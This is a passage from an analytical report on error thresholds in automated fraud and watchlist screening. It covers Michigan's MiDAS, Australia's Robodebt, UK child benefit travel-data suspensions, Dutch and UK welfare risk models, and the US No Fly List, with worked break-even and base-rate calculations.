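| By computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% | 0.07 |
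| By computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% | 0.18 |
| By computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% | 1.3 |

Involving staff raised the break-even ratio about sevenfold but left it far below 5, partly because staff often relied on the same averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in the first 14,454 of these cases to averaging. The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have committed fraud that it could no longer prove.

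A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still have been ineligible. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Suppose that was true of 60% of the 34,166 computer-only findings that the state reversed. MiDAS would then have correctly flagged an overpayment in some 26,500 cases and wrongly flagged one in 13,700, a break-even ratio of 1.9. On that assumption, its flags were a mediocre guide to overpayments and a very poor one to fraud, but the state could have used them to ask people for their weekly payslips.

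Carr reports that many of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, which a court approved in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people shared the money, because the state supreme court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The state had separately begun refunding $20.8 million after its review. A federal lawsuit against the agency's supervisors failed because the appeals court held that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based only on a discrepancy found by a computer.

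### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia made the same arithmetic mistake with annual rather than quarterly earnings. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held one total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with the earnings each person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

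Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of the Australian tax year, then studied on a student benefit for the second half. Her test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. The example below follows her pattern of work and study but uses invented amounts.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | None | $500 |
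| Earnings assumed after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

This student earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights, but averaging assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce her payment by $300, so the system calculates a $300 overpayment for each of the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing and received the benefit. These add up to a calculated debt of $3,900, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

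The department could have predicted this before it began. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the royal commission on the scheme, wrote in an article on Austaxpolicy that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was below 3% for youth payments, about 5% for the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Averaging could therefore rarely produce the right amount. That doesn't mean more than 90% of the debts were entirely false, because someone with uneven earnings may also have under-reported them.

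The scheme asked recipients to disprove its assumption about their income and demanded repayment from those who did not. Some of the suspected overpayments dated back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a former student might need payslips from a café job she had held five years earlier, perhaps at a business that had since closed. If she had no payslips, the debt stood, however small the chance that she had under-reported her earnings.

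No one can weigh the two errors without knowing how a system makes them. The royal commission found that the proposal cabinet ministers approved in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal advice against it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing that proposal and the other by misleading the national ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

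In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Child benefit and missing return journeys

The United Kingdom's child benefit suspensions relied on real but incomplete evidence about each family. Parents can generally claim only while they live in the UK, and many who emigrate forget or neglect to report it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, asked the Home Office to find claimants whose travel records suggested they had been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

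The records came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before a flight, so they included people who had planned to leave but stayed at home. One family missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others flew out and came back by ferry or train, or flew from Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and over the land border. In each case, the records showed no return journey, so the residents appeared to have emigrated.

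HMRC knew about these gaps, so in a 2024 pilot its staff first looked for recent UK wages in the payroll tax system. This check used a different source from the one that produced the flag, as did Texas's check of driving-licence records. It removed 527 of the 4,183 people from the investigation. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence.

Before the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. Experienced staff were not available, and managers thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The Home Office search also widened from the last 12 months to the last five years, which HMRC did not notice at first. The search could now flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born.

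By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. After complaints from parents and press reports, it ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By April 2026 it had found 59% of the claimants eligible and 38% ineligible, with 3% still unresolved.

| Group | Ineligible | Eligible | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, payments suspended | 2,245 | 1,411 | 1.6 |
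| Rollout, payments suspended | 9,010 | 14,156 | 0.64 |
| Rollout, if the payroll check had come first | 9,010 | 8,829 | 1.0 |

The last row leaves out the 5,327 people whom the simplified check eventually cleared. Running that check first would have closed a bit less than half of the gap between the rollout and the pilot. The rest may come from the longer search period or from differences in how people could prove eligibility. In the pilot, HMRC ended payments to anyone who didn't respond, so some "ineligible" claimants may have been eligible parents who missed a letter. In the rollout, a phone call could be enough, so some "eligible" claimants may have been living abroad. The true ratios were probably closer together than those in the table.

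In its planning, HMRC counted the cost of a false retention but hardly any cost for a false removal. It expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, a figure that leaves out the costs to families. Its equality assessment described the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden", but many had to complete a 14-page form with 73 questions while they received no money. The National Audit Office found that HMRC did no formal risk assessment before deciding to move the payroll check.

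### Stopping payment at the flag

A wrong flag does more harm when it stops the payment as well as opening an inquiry, even though the share of wrong flags is the same. An eligible parent has to find bank statements and travel bookings in either case, but must do so without the income if the payment has stopped.

At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension withholds about £360. Eligible parents get this money back later, while suspending ineligible parents saves it. At the rollout's break-even ratio of 0.64, suspending every family as soon as it was flagged did more good than harm only if the eight-week wait cost an eligible family less than about £230. If HMRC could have recovered half of any overpayment later, the limit would be £115. A well-off family might not mind the wait, but the cost could be many times higher for a family that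 misses a rent payment.

A month's notice for everyone would have used up only about 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved, even if HMRC had recovered none of the extra payments. HMRC found 9,010 people ineligible, and paying each of them for one more month, at about £195 for two children, would have cost roughly £1.8 million.

HMRC adopted this approach when it restarted the checks in March 2026. It now runs the payroll check first, uses ferry and rail records as well as flights, and excludes claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Everyone else has at least a month to reply before payments stop, and a further month before HMRC decides. This reduces the harm to people who don't reply, but those who never open the letter can still lose their payments. HMRC began with 50 new cases a week and later doubled that. In a later letter to Parliament, it said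 it had ended the trial phase and moved to a "controlled business-as-usual process". The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other UK benefits, is considering using the same travel data.

### What a model learns from past investigations

Developers can train a model to score claimants without writing a rule about wages or flights. They give it the files of people the agency has already investigated, each labeled with whether the investigators found a problem. The model learns which characteristics are common among the people with problems and scores current claimants accordingly. The quality of the score therefore depends on what the labels record and whose files they come from.

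The labels used to train fraud models often record only that a payment was wrong. Gilman notes that most overpayments of US food stamps result from unintentional mistakes by recipients, officials or programmers. Someone with two part-time jobs, changing hours and a child who moves between households has many more facts to report than someone with no income, and more chances to get one wrong. A model trained on those labels will therefore give high scores to people with complicated lives. Those scores can help an agency find claimants who need help correcting their records, but they are poor evidence of fraud.

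The other problem is that nobody knows whether people who were never investigated made an error. Suppose investigators check self-employed claimants only after a tip-off, and other claimants at random. Because tip-offs are often right, they find errors in half of the self-employed people they check, although only 10% of all self-employed claimants have made one. A model trained on these files will give self-employed claimants scores of about 0.5, five times too high. If the agency opens an inquiry whenever the score exceeds 0.3, it will investigate all of them when it should investigate hardly any. The usual calibration test will not reveal this, because developers run it on files selected in the same way.

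The opposite can happen to a group that investigators have always trusted. With few cases on file, the model has little data on what fraud in that group looks like, so it gives those people low scores and the agency continues to investigate few of them. Next year's training data will contain even fewer. An agency can break this cycle by investigating a small random sample every year, regardless of score. It can then use those files to estimate how common errors are and how many the model misses. The drawback is that some people who have done nothing wrong will be investigated.

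Rule-based systems have the same limitation. HMRC's pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, but HMRC investigated only those the travel data flagged. The pilot could therefore measure precision, but not how many parents had emigrated without being flagged.

### Rotterdam's ranked list

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a trained model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published an analysis in 2023. The developers had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, with 315 pieces of information about each person. These included facts, such as age and the length of past relationships, and caseworkers' impressions. The labels on the investigations did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Being a woman, being a parent or struggling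 with Dutch could each raise a person's risk score.

The city investigated the people with the highest scores, as many as its staff could handle. A mother ranked 1,200th would therefore be investigated in a year when staff could handle 1,500 cases but not in a year when they could handle 1,000.

A high score from Rotterdam's model led to an investigation rather than an automatic loss of benefits, but an investigation can be intrusive. Officials may go through months of bank statements or visit someone's home, and a mistake they find may lead to a fine or a cut in benefits. If the model flags one group more often, investigators will find more of that group's mistakes, even if other groups make just as many. The city stopped using the model in 2021 after its auditors criticised the risk of bias.

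### Amsterdam's attempt to choose its errors openly

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The model screened applicants rather than people already receiving benefits, but the city faced the same choice between errors. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The city used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out nationality, gender and age. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

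Most importantly, the city decided in advance to judge fairness by how often the model flagged people in each group whose applications did not need investigating. The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can be correlated with it. The developers then reweighted the training cases until the gap largely disappeared in their tests.

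In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on roughly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project late that year.

A few thousand past cases may include only a few from each group, so a correction that works on them may fail on new applicants. Because Amsterdam had stated in advance what it wanted from Smart Check, it could recognise after three months that the model did not deliver it, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for about four years. Smart Check's failure therefore does not show that a city should avoid choosing in advance which errors to accept.

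### The Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions still uses a model of this kind. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, normally wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance. Since 2021 the model has scored these requests and referred the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. Even with this review, a delay or wrong refusal may leave a claimant with nothing to live on.

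Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that employees declined about 7,000 referred requests over three years, saving less than £5 million, or at most about £710 per refusal. A wrong approval is therefore a fairly small loss, perhaps no larger than the harm to an eligible applicant who goes five weeks without money. The department says the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk. If that means three times better than choosing requests at random, and 2% of requests are fraudulent, then 6% of the referrals would be correct and employees would have to recognise the other 94% as legitimate.

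The department's fairness analysis compared how often the model referred applicants in different groups and how often employees then declined their requests. Applicants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, but once they were referred, employees were less likely to decline their requests. In effect, the model selected older applicants on weaker evidence. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

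The results for nationality were harder to interpret. The model referred foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees declined the referred requests at the same rate in both groups, so by that measure the referrals were equally accurate. Amsterdam's measure could still show a disparity. Suppose the model refers 1,000 of 10,000 foreign applicants and 500 of 10,000 UK applicants, and half of the referrals in each group are correct. It has then wrongly referred 500 foreign applicants and 250 UK applicants, so an honest foreign applicant is about twice as likely to be wrongly referred.

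When fraud is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model generally can't have both the same precision and the same rate of wrong referrals in each group. Equal precision makes a flag equally strong evidence of fraud in every group, while equal rates of wrong referral mean that honest people face the same risk whichever group they belong to. An agency has to decide which of these matters more, and the answer may depend on how much harm a wrong flag does. Precision may be the better guide if a flag leads only to a phone call, but the risk to honest applicants deserves more weight if a flag leaves them without money.

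Both measures also treat employees' decisions as correct. An employee who knows that the model has flagged a request as risky may be more likely to decline it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The department could test this by mixing some unflagged requests into the queue without telling employees which ones they are.

As of April 2026 the model remained in use. The department had promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and planned to publish an assessment of its effectiveness that year. The department had been able to test fully for only one legally protected characteristic, age, because it lacked enough data on others, such as race. It has also withheld many of the details that outsiders would need to check the model, saying they could help fraudsters.

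### Fraud that checks have stopped

Some of these systems replaced very weak controls. The Department for Work and Pensions used to interview every applicant for an advance in person. After it let people apply online, the National Audit Office found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in roughly 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. New controls reduced the estimated annual loss to between £20 million and £85 million by 2021–22, and to between zero and £60 million by 2024–25. This is good evidence that checking works, but the model accounts directly for less than £2 million a year, and the department credits most of the reduction to its other controls.

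The evidence for the child benefit checks is more direct. HMRC had no reliable way to find parents who emigrated without reporting it, and after the first claim most parents did not have to confirm their eligibility until a child turned 16. An error could therefore last for years. In the pilot, 61% of the inquiries led HMRC to end a claim, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. Even in the badly run rollout, HMRC identified 9,010 ineligible claimants.

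Targeted checks can also save eligible people time. HMRC's alternative was to ask all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. At ten minutes for each of the 6.9 million families, that would take more than a million hours. The 14,156 eligible claimants in the rollout would have had to spend over 80 hours each to match that total. This comparison counts only time, so it supports using flags to open an inquiry, but it doesn't justify stopping anyone's payments while the inquiry is under way.

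An agency without an estimate of how much fraud there is cannot tell in advance whether a screen is likely to help. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, for example, states in a July 2026 reply, *Official Information Act request*, that it uses no AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud and has no estimate of the total amount of such fraud. If it ever buys such a system, investigating a few thousand randomly chosen claims would give it a base rate, which it could use to predict how many of the vendor's flags would be wrong.

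## No-fly lists: exclusion on suspicion

A security agency bars people from flying on suspicion, for reasons it mostly keeps secret. It seldom learns whether it was right about someone, because the person never boards and nobody finds out what they would have done. A benefits agency, by contrast, can investigate a claimant and establish whether the payments were correct.

### From nomination to the No Fly List

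*Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how the US government decides whom to bar. An intelligence or law-enforcement agency nominates a person to the terrorist watchlist, which holds names, birth dates, photographs and fingerprints. Nominations for international terrorism pass through the National Counterterrorism Center. Its database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. Only the FBI nominates people for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, makes the final decision in both cases.

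The usual test for placing someone on the US terrorism watchlist is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is, has been or intends to be involved in terrorism, which includes preparing for it or helping others. For the No Fly List, the part of the watchlist with the harshest effect, the person must also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of some other violent terrorist act that they are capable of carrying out.

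| Part of the watchlist | Test | Main effect on US citizens or permanent residents |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion and one of the threats above | Cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion and further criteria, which are secret | Extra searches at the airport |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Extra searches at the airport |
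| Other suspects | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | A link to a suspect, without reasonable suspicion | May lose access to faster airport screening |

Grading the consequences this way makes sense because a search does an innocent person much less harm than a ban. But the extra condition for the No Fly List concerns the kind of threat a person poses, and GAO mentions no higher standard of evidence for the list.

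Reasonable suspicion has no official percentage. Critics from the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, argue in Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* that an agency need only think someone might meet the criteria, even if they probably don't. If that means a 20% chance, the agency is willing to list four innocent people for each person involved in terrorism, which implies a cost ratio of 0.25. The agency may also consider race, religion or national origin if it is not the only reason for the listing, so one of these factors can push a person over the threshold without further evidence of what they have done.

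### Listed by mistake or mistaken for someone listed

The standard of suspicion determines how many innocent people agencies put on the list. A separate threshold, the match rule, determines how many other travellers the airport system wrongly matches to people on it.

The government does not publish its rule for matching airline passengers to the no-fly list, but the earlier voter-roll example gives an idea of how much the rule matters. Suppose the list contains 50,000 people, each with a name as common as the woman's in that example, and 10 million other people fly.

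| Fields that must agree | Wrong matches expected |
|---|---|
| Full name | 2.5 million |
| Full name and birth year | About 42,000 |
| Full name and birth date | 125 |

The strictest matching rule would let a listed man board if his passport spelled "Mohammed" differently from his intelligence file. A looser rule would catch him along with many strangers, mostly people with similar names, so the burden would fall unevenly on them. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil-rights group, analyzed leaked data and found that the watchlists consisted almost entirely of "Muslim names", according to Just Security.

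The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. It found that 40% of people initially flagged as possible matches were not the person on the list, according to Just Security. If officials acted on every initial match, the break-even ratio would be at most 60/40, or 1.5, and lower if some of the people on the list did not belong there. The 40% figure also covers encounters other than flights, such as border crossings and traffic stops, so the rate for airline passengers could be quite different.

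Officials can correct a mistaken match without changing the rule for everyone. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, keeps a Cleared List of people it has previously confused with someone on the watchlist. People on the list receive a seven-digit number to enter when they book a flight, but they have to apply for it, usually after they have already been misidentified.

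Some people are listed because of a clerical error that neither threshold would prevent. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. The form asked him to tick the lists on which she should not be placed, but he did the opposite. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained her because she was on the No Fly List. She was allowed to fly home the next day, but the State Department then revoked her visa.

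Ibrahim sued, and the agent discovered his mistake only when lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013, nearly nine years after he made it. By then the government had conceded that she posed no threat. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), a federal judge ordered the government to trace the error through its databases and correct every record that relied on it. Removing her from the No Fly List had not been enough, because other agencies had copied the information.

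### The list's size and its known faults

The oversight board put the whole terrorism watchlist at more than a million people, including about 6,000 Americans. Only some people on the watchlist are on the No Fly List, for which the government publishes no current total. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) reports a CBS investigation's figure of about 2 million for the watchlist, which it says began with about 120,000 people.

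The two totals may be compatible. A suspect who uses several names can have several records, and in 2009 the watchlist had just over two records per person, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). If CBS's total of 2 million was a count of records and that average still held, the list would have covered slightly fewer than a million people.

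That 2009 audit also examined 68,669 identities that the FBI had supplied and found that 35% were linked to outdated terrorism classifications or to cases unrelated to terrorism. The widely quoted claim that the audit found a 35% error rate comes from an American Civil Liberties Union press release, *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. The audit did not find that error rate. The records were suspect, but some of the people could still have belonged on the list.

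The auditors therefore looked more closely at 164 people from the suspect group. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that 94 of these listings, or 57%, should already have been removed or could no longer be justified. If the sample was typical, about 20% of the FBI's identities were wrongly on the watchlist for this reason. The true share may have been higher, since this estimate assumes no errors among the 65% of identities outside the suspect group.

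The ACLU also said the audit strongly suggested that "hundreds of thousands of people" were being wrongly identified as terrorists. The watchlist contained only about 400,000 people at the time, so roughly half of them would have to be innocent for that to be true. The FBI identities in the audit were about 6% of the total, and their error rate may not apply to names from other agencies.

The audit did find serious failures in removing people from the watchlist. For 59 of the people the FBI had wrongly kept on it, the average delay was 1,112 days, or about three years. In a separate sample of 85 closed investigations, the FBI failed to remove seven people and removed another 61 late.

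In 32 of 216 investigations, the FBI made the opposite mistake and failed to nominate someone its own policy required it to nominate. Nominations took 42 days on average, although the normal limit was 20. Twelve people who were left off the watchlist or added late may have crossed the US border while unlisted. In two-thirds of the cases that needed an update, agents had failed to add new identifying details, such as a passport number. Missing details make it easier both to overlook a suspect and to confuse a stranger with one, so better record-keeping would have reduced both errors without changing the standard of suspicion.

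A later audit found no investigations with missing nominations, Courthouse News reports. Outdated entries have been harder to fix. Officials told CBS that some people should probably come off the watchlist, but that they lacked the staff to check every file regularly. The oversight board confirmed that the government prioritizes new information over reviewing old information. The cut-off set by staff capacity is therefore biased, because adding names mainly prevents false retentions and reviewing old entries mainly prevents false removals.

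In December 2023, a Senate committee called for a full review of the listings and repairs to the appeals process, according to The Washington Times (2023). In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations, including that the National Counterterrorism Center annually review the Americans it had nominated. Every agency that commented agreed with the recommendations addressed to it, but by August GAO considered only one of the 24 complete.

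### Does the risk of catastrophe justify a low threshold?

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a plane carrying nearly 300 people as it approached Detroit. His father had warned US embassy officials about him, and he was in the National Counterterrorism Center's database, but nobody had put him on the No Fly List. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

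A mistake like that could kill hundreds of people, which seems to justify barring someone on very slight evidence. With the earlier figures of 200 deaths and $10 million a life, a false retention that leads to an attack costs $2 billion. If wrongly barring someone costs that person $20,000 a year, or 1/100,000 as much, the agency should bar anyone with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a plane that year.

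Whether this justifies a long list depends on how rare attackers are and what else would stop them. Nobody outside the government has good figures for either, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 million people fly in a year and two intend to destroy a plane. A rule based on suspicion flags 90% of attackers, or 1.8 people on average, and 0.1% of everyone else, or 100,000 people. Each flagged person has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of being an attacker. That is above the threshold, so the agency should bar all of them if the list is the only protection.

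In reality, ordinary screening would stop some attackers at the checkpoint. Suppose it would stop 90% of them. Barring everyone flagged would then prevent only a tenth as much harm. The agency could instead search flagged people thoroughly before each flight, as it does people on the Selectee List. Suppose this costs an innocent person $500 a year in lost time and missed flights, and catches 80% of the attackers who would get through ordinary screening.

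| Other screening | Deaths per attack | Action against everyone flagged | Harm prevented | Cost to innocent people | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Bar | $3.60bn | $2.00bn | $1.60bn |
| Stops 90% | 200 | Bar | $0.36bn | $2.00bn | −$1.64bn |
| Stops 90% | 200 | Search | $0.29bn | $0.05bn | $0.24bn |
| Stops 90% | 3,000 | Bar | $5.40bn | $2.00bn | $3.40bn |
| Stops 90% | 3,000 | Search | $4.32bn | $0.05bn | $4.27bn |

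Once other screening exists, barring everyone flagged does more harm than good if an attack kills 200 people. If an attack kills 3,000, roughly the toll of 11 September 2001, barring them is better than doing nothing but still worse than searching them. A possible catastrophe is therefore a good reason to take precautions against unlikely attackers, but the agency still has to show that a ban would prevent enough harm that a search would not.

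The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a ban cost an innocent person $10,000 a year instead of $20,000, barring people would be slightly better than searching them in the 3,000-death case. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which could favour either barring or searching. The list might discourage someone from attempting an attack, or a terrorist group might send someone who isn't on it.

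Agencies also have much stronger evidence against some flagged people than others, so they can treat them differently. With the 200-death figures, barring a person is better than searching them if their chance of attempting an attack is above about 1 in 2,000. Someone who has bought explosives and studied flight schedules would easily exceed that, but a suspect's distant acquaintance probably would not.

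The threshold of 1 in 2,000 is far below any ordinary standard of proof, so the catastrophe argument is partly right. But that threshold is for the chance that a person will attack a plane, while reasonable suspicion covers any involvement in terrorism. If a person is 20% likely to be involved, and one in 500 people who are involved would attack a plane, the person's chance of doing so is 1 in 2,500. This is below the threshold, so the agency should search the person rather than bar them. The extra condition for the No Fly List is therefore essential, and the agency needs separate evidence that a person meets it.

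### Why the error rates are unknown

To estimate the rate of false removals, a researcher would need to know how many people are on the No Fly List and how many of them are harmless. The government keeps the size of the list secret. It also can't observe how many people on the list are harmless, because if a barred person never attacks anyone, they may have been harmless all along or the ban may have stopped them.

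Auditors with access to the files can check only whether the evidence meets the standard. If the standard is low, a list with no errors by that measure would still include many innocent people. At a threshold of 20%, four out of five people who only just meet it are innocent, and an auditor would count all of them as correctly listed.

False retentions become visible only when someone attempts an attack. Attempts are so rare that a year without one could mean the list works, other screening works or nobody tried. Just Security notes that the government has never publicly demonstrated that the watchlists improve security, and criticises the oversight board for not recommending ways to measure this. Agencies also prevented the board from publishing some kinds of information they had previously let it disclose.

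GAO counted 289 watchlist-related complaints that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents filed through the government's complaints process between December 2021 and September 2023.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Mistaken for someone on the watchlist | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 |

Without the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 268 remain. The oversight board was probably describing the same group when it found that about a third of 268 had been removed, so the two reports should not be counted as independent evidence.

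Of the 268 people, 171 kept the same status and 97 were removed or downgraded, a ratio of about 1.8. This shouldn't be treated as the list's break-even ratio, because people who complain may have better cases than those who don't, and some may have been listed correctly before their circumstances changed. The decisions to keep people listed came from the same agencies that maintain the watchlist, so they don't prove that those listings were right. The figures also cover the whole watchlist, and many complaints were about extra searches.

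### Challenging a decision based on secret evidence

Travellers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The program received about 20,000 complaints from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents in the period GAO studied, of which only 1.5% involved the watchlist. Most of the others had a different cause, such as random selection for a search. The department normally does not reveal in its reply whether the person is on the watchlist.

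As an exception, Americans and permanent residents who have been refused boarding because they are on the No Fly List can ask for confirmation that they are listed and, where possible, the reasons. They can then submit evidence in reply. If they appeal again, the head of TSA can keep them on the list, remove them, downgrade them or ask the Threat Screening Center to reconsider. Nine people asked for more information in the period GAO studied. By the end of it, one had been downgraded and the other eight were still waiting. One person took a case to the final stage and stayed on the list. GAO recommended overall time limits for the process.

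Secret evidence makes it hard to correct even a simple mistake. A man told only that he has suspicious contacts can't explain that one of them is his cousin's landlord. Ibrahim couldn't point out the error on her form because she had no way of seeing it until she sued.

The government introduced the fuller process after losing *Latif v. Holder* in 2014. Thirteen people had challenged their apparent inclusion on the No Fly List, which DHS TRIP would neither confirm nor explain. Judge Anna Brown ruled that this violated their right to due process because the low standard of suspicion and one-sided record together created a high risk of error. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the revised process for the plaintiffs who remained on the list, even though it still let the government withhold some of its reasons and evidence.

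People who get off the list may still not know how to stay off it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant. The government took him off the list in 2016, after he sued, and argued that this ended the case. It promised not to list him again based on the information it had at the time. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed his lawsuit to continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for doing the same things again. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

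The government's main reason for secrecy is that disclosure could expose its sources and methods. GAO reports that officials also fear suspects would change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. If DHS TRIP told everyone their status, a terrorist group could have each member apply and then choose one who was not on the list.

This argument is weaker for the No Fly List than for the rest of the watchlist, because a group can already test whether someone is barred by buying them a ticket. Someone on the Selectee List may not know whether an extra search was random. The oversight board recommended telling Americans that they are on the Selectee List if they complain after repeated extra searches. The reasons for a listing are more sensitive than the status itself, since they could identify an informant. The board also suggested letting lawyers with security clearance see classified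 evidence on their clients' behalf.

Neither proposal would help most people on the watchlist. About 6,000 of the more than a million people on it are Americans, so a right limited to Americans could benefit fewer than 1%. Foreign citizens abroad may have family or work in the United States, but DHS TRIP will not tell them whether they are on the No Fly List.

### New uses and weaker oversight in 2026

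*How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (Figueroa, July 2026) describes a formal agreement that expanded how TSA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement can use passenger data. This can make a wrong match more harmful. A match rule that was acceptable when the worst outcome was a missed flight may be too loose if a wrong match can also lead to an immigration arrest.

The FBI was looking for AI tools to flag Americans before they act, according to Reason's *Minority report* (2026), which describes the watchlist's focus as shifting towards domestic dissent. The base rate for such a tool would be very low. Suppose 1,000 of 260 million adults would commit an attack, and the tool flagged 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 260,000 innocent people, or roughly 289 for every attacker it caught. A flag might justify a closer look at information the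 FBI already held, but it would be far too weak to justify putting someone on the No Fly List.

Outside scrutiny of the No Fly List has weakened, although these developments do not themselves change the list's criteria or the rules of DHS TRIP. President Trump dismissed the oversight board's Democratic members days after it published its watchlist report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board had only one member by April 2026. Board members can examine classified files, so the board's decline removes one of the few independent ways to find out whether people on the list belong there.

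## Who sets the threshold and which errors they answer for

A legislature can write a standard of proof into law, but how much evidence it takes in practice to end a person's benefits or remove them from the voter roll also depends on later choices. An agency sets targets, a contractor chooses the software's settings, and a local official decides what to do with each case the software flags.

Suppose the law lets a benefits agency stop a payment only if the claimant is more likely than not to be ineligible. The contractor's software flags everyone above 30%, because that is the product's default. To clear cases quickly, the agency tells staff to stop payment in any flagged case where the claimant hasn't answered a letter within ten days. A claimant with a 35% chance of being ineligible is away, misses the letter and loses the benefit. If eligible people miss letters as often as ineligible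 people do, the missed letter is no evidence that the claimant is ineligible. The effective threshold is therefore 30% instead of 50%, which lowers the implied cost of a false removal relative to a false retention from 1 to 0.43, though nobody decided to change it.

| Choice | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard, and penalties for errors | The legislature | Anyone |
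| Targets and deadlines | The agency | Agency staff, and the public if the agency publishes them |
| What triggers a flag | The contractor, or the agency if its contract allows | The contractor and perhaps a few agency staff |
| What happens after a flag | Caseworkers or county officials, within the agency's rules | The official, and the affected person if a notice explains it |

The decisive choice can come at any of these stages. Michigan's legislature had set the penalty that made MiDAS so harmful, while an agency cut the accuracy target for SAVE. Florida told its contractor to match names loosely and left the checking to counties.

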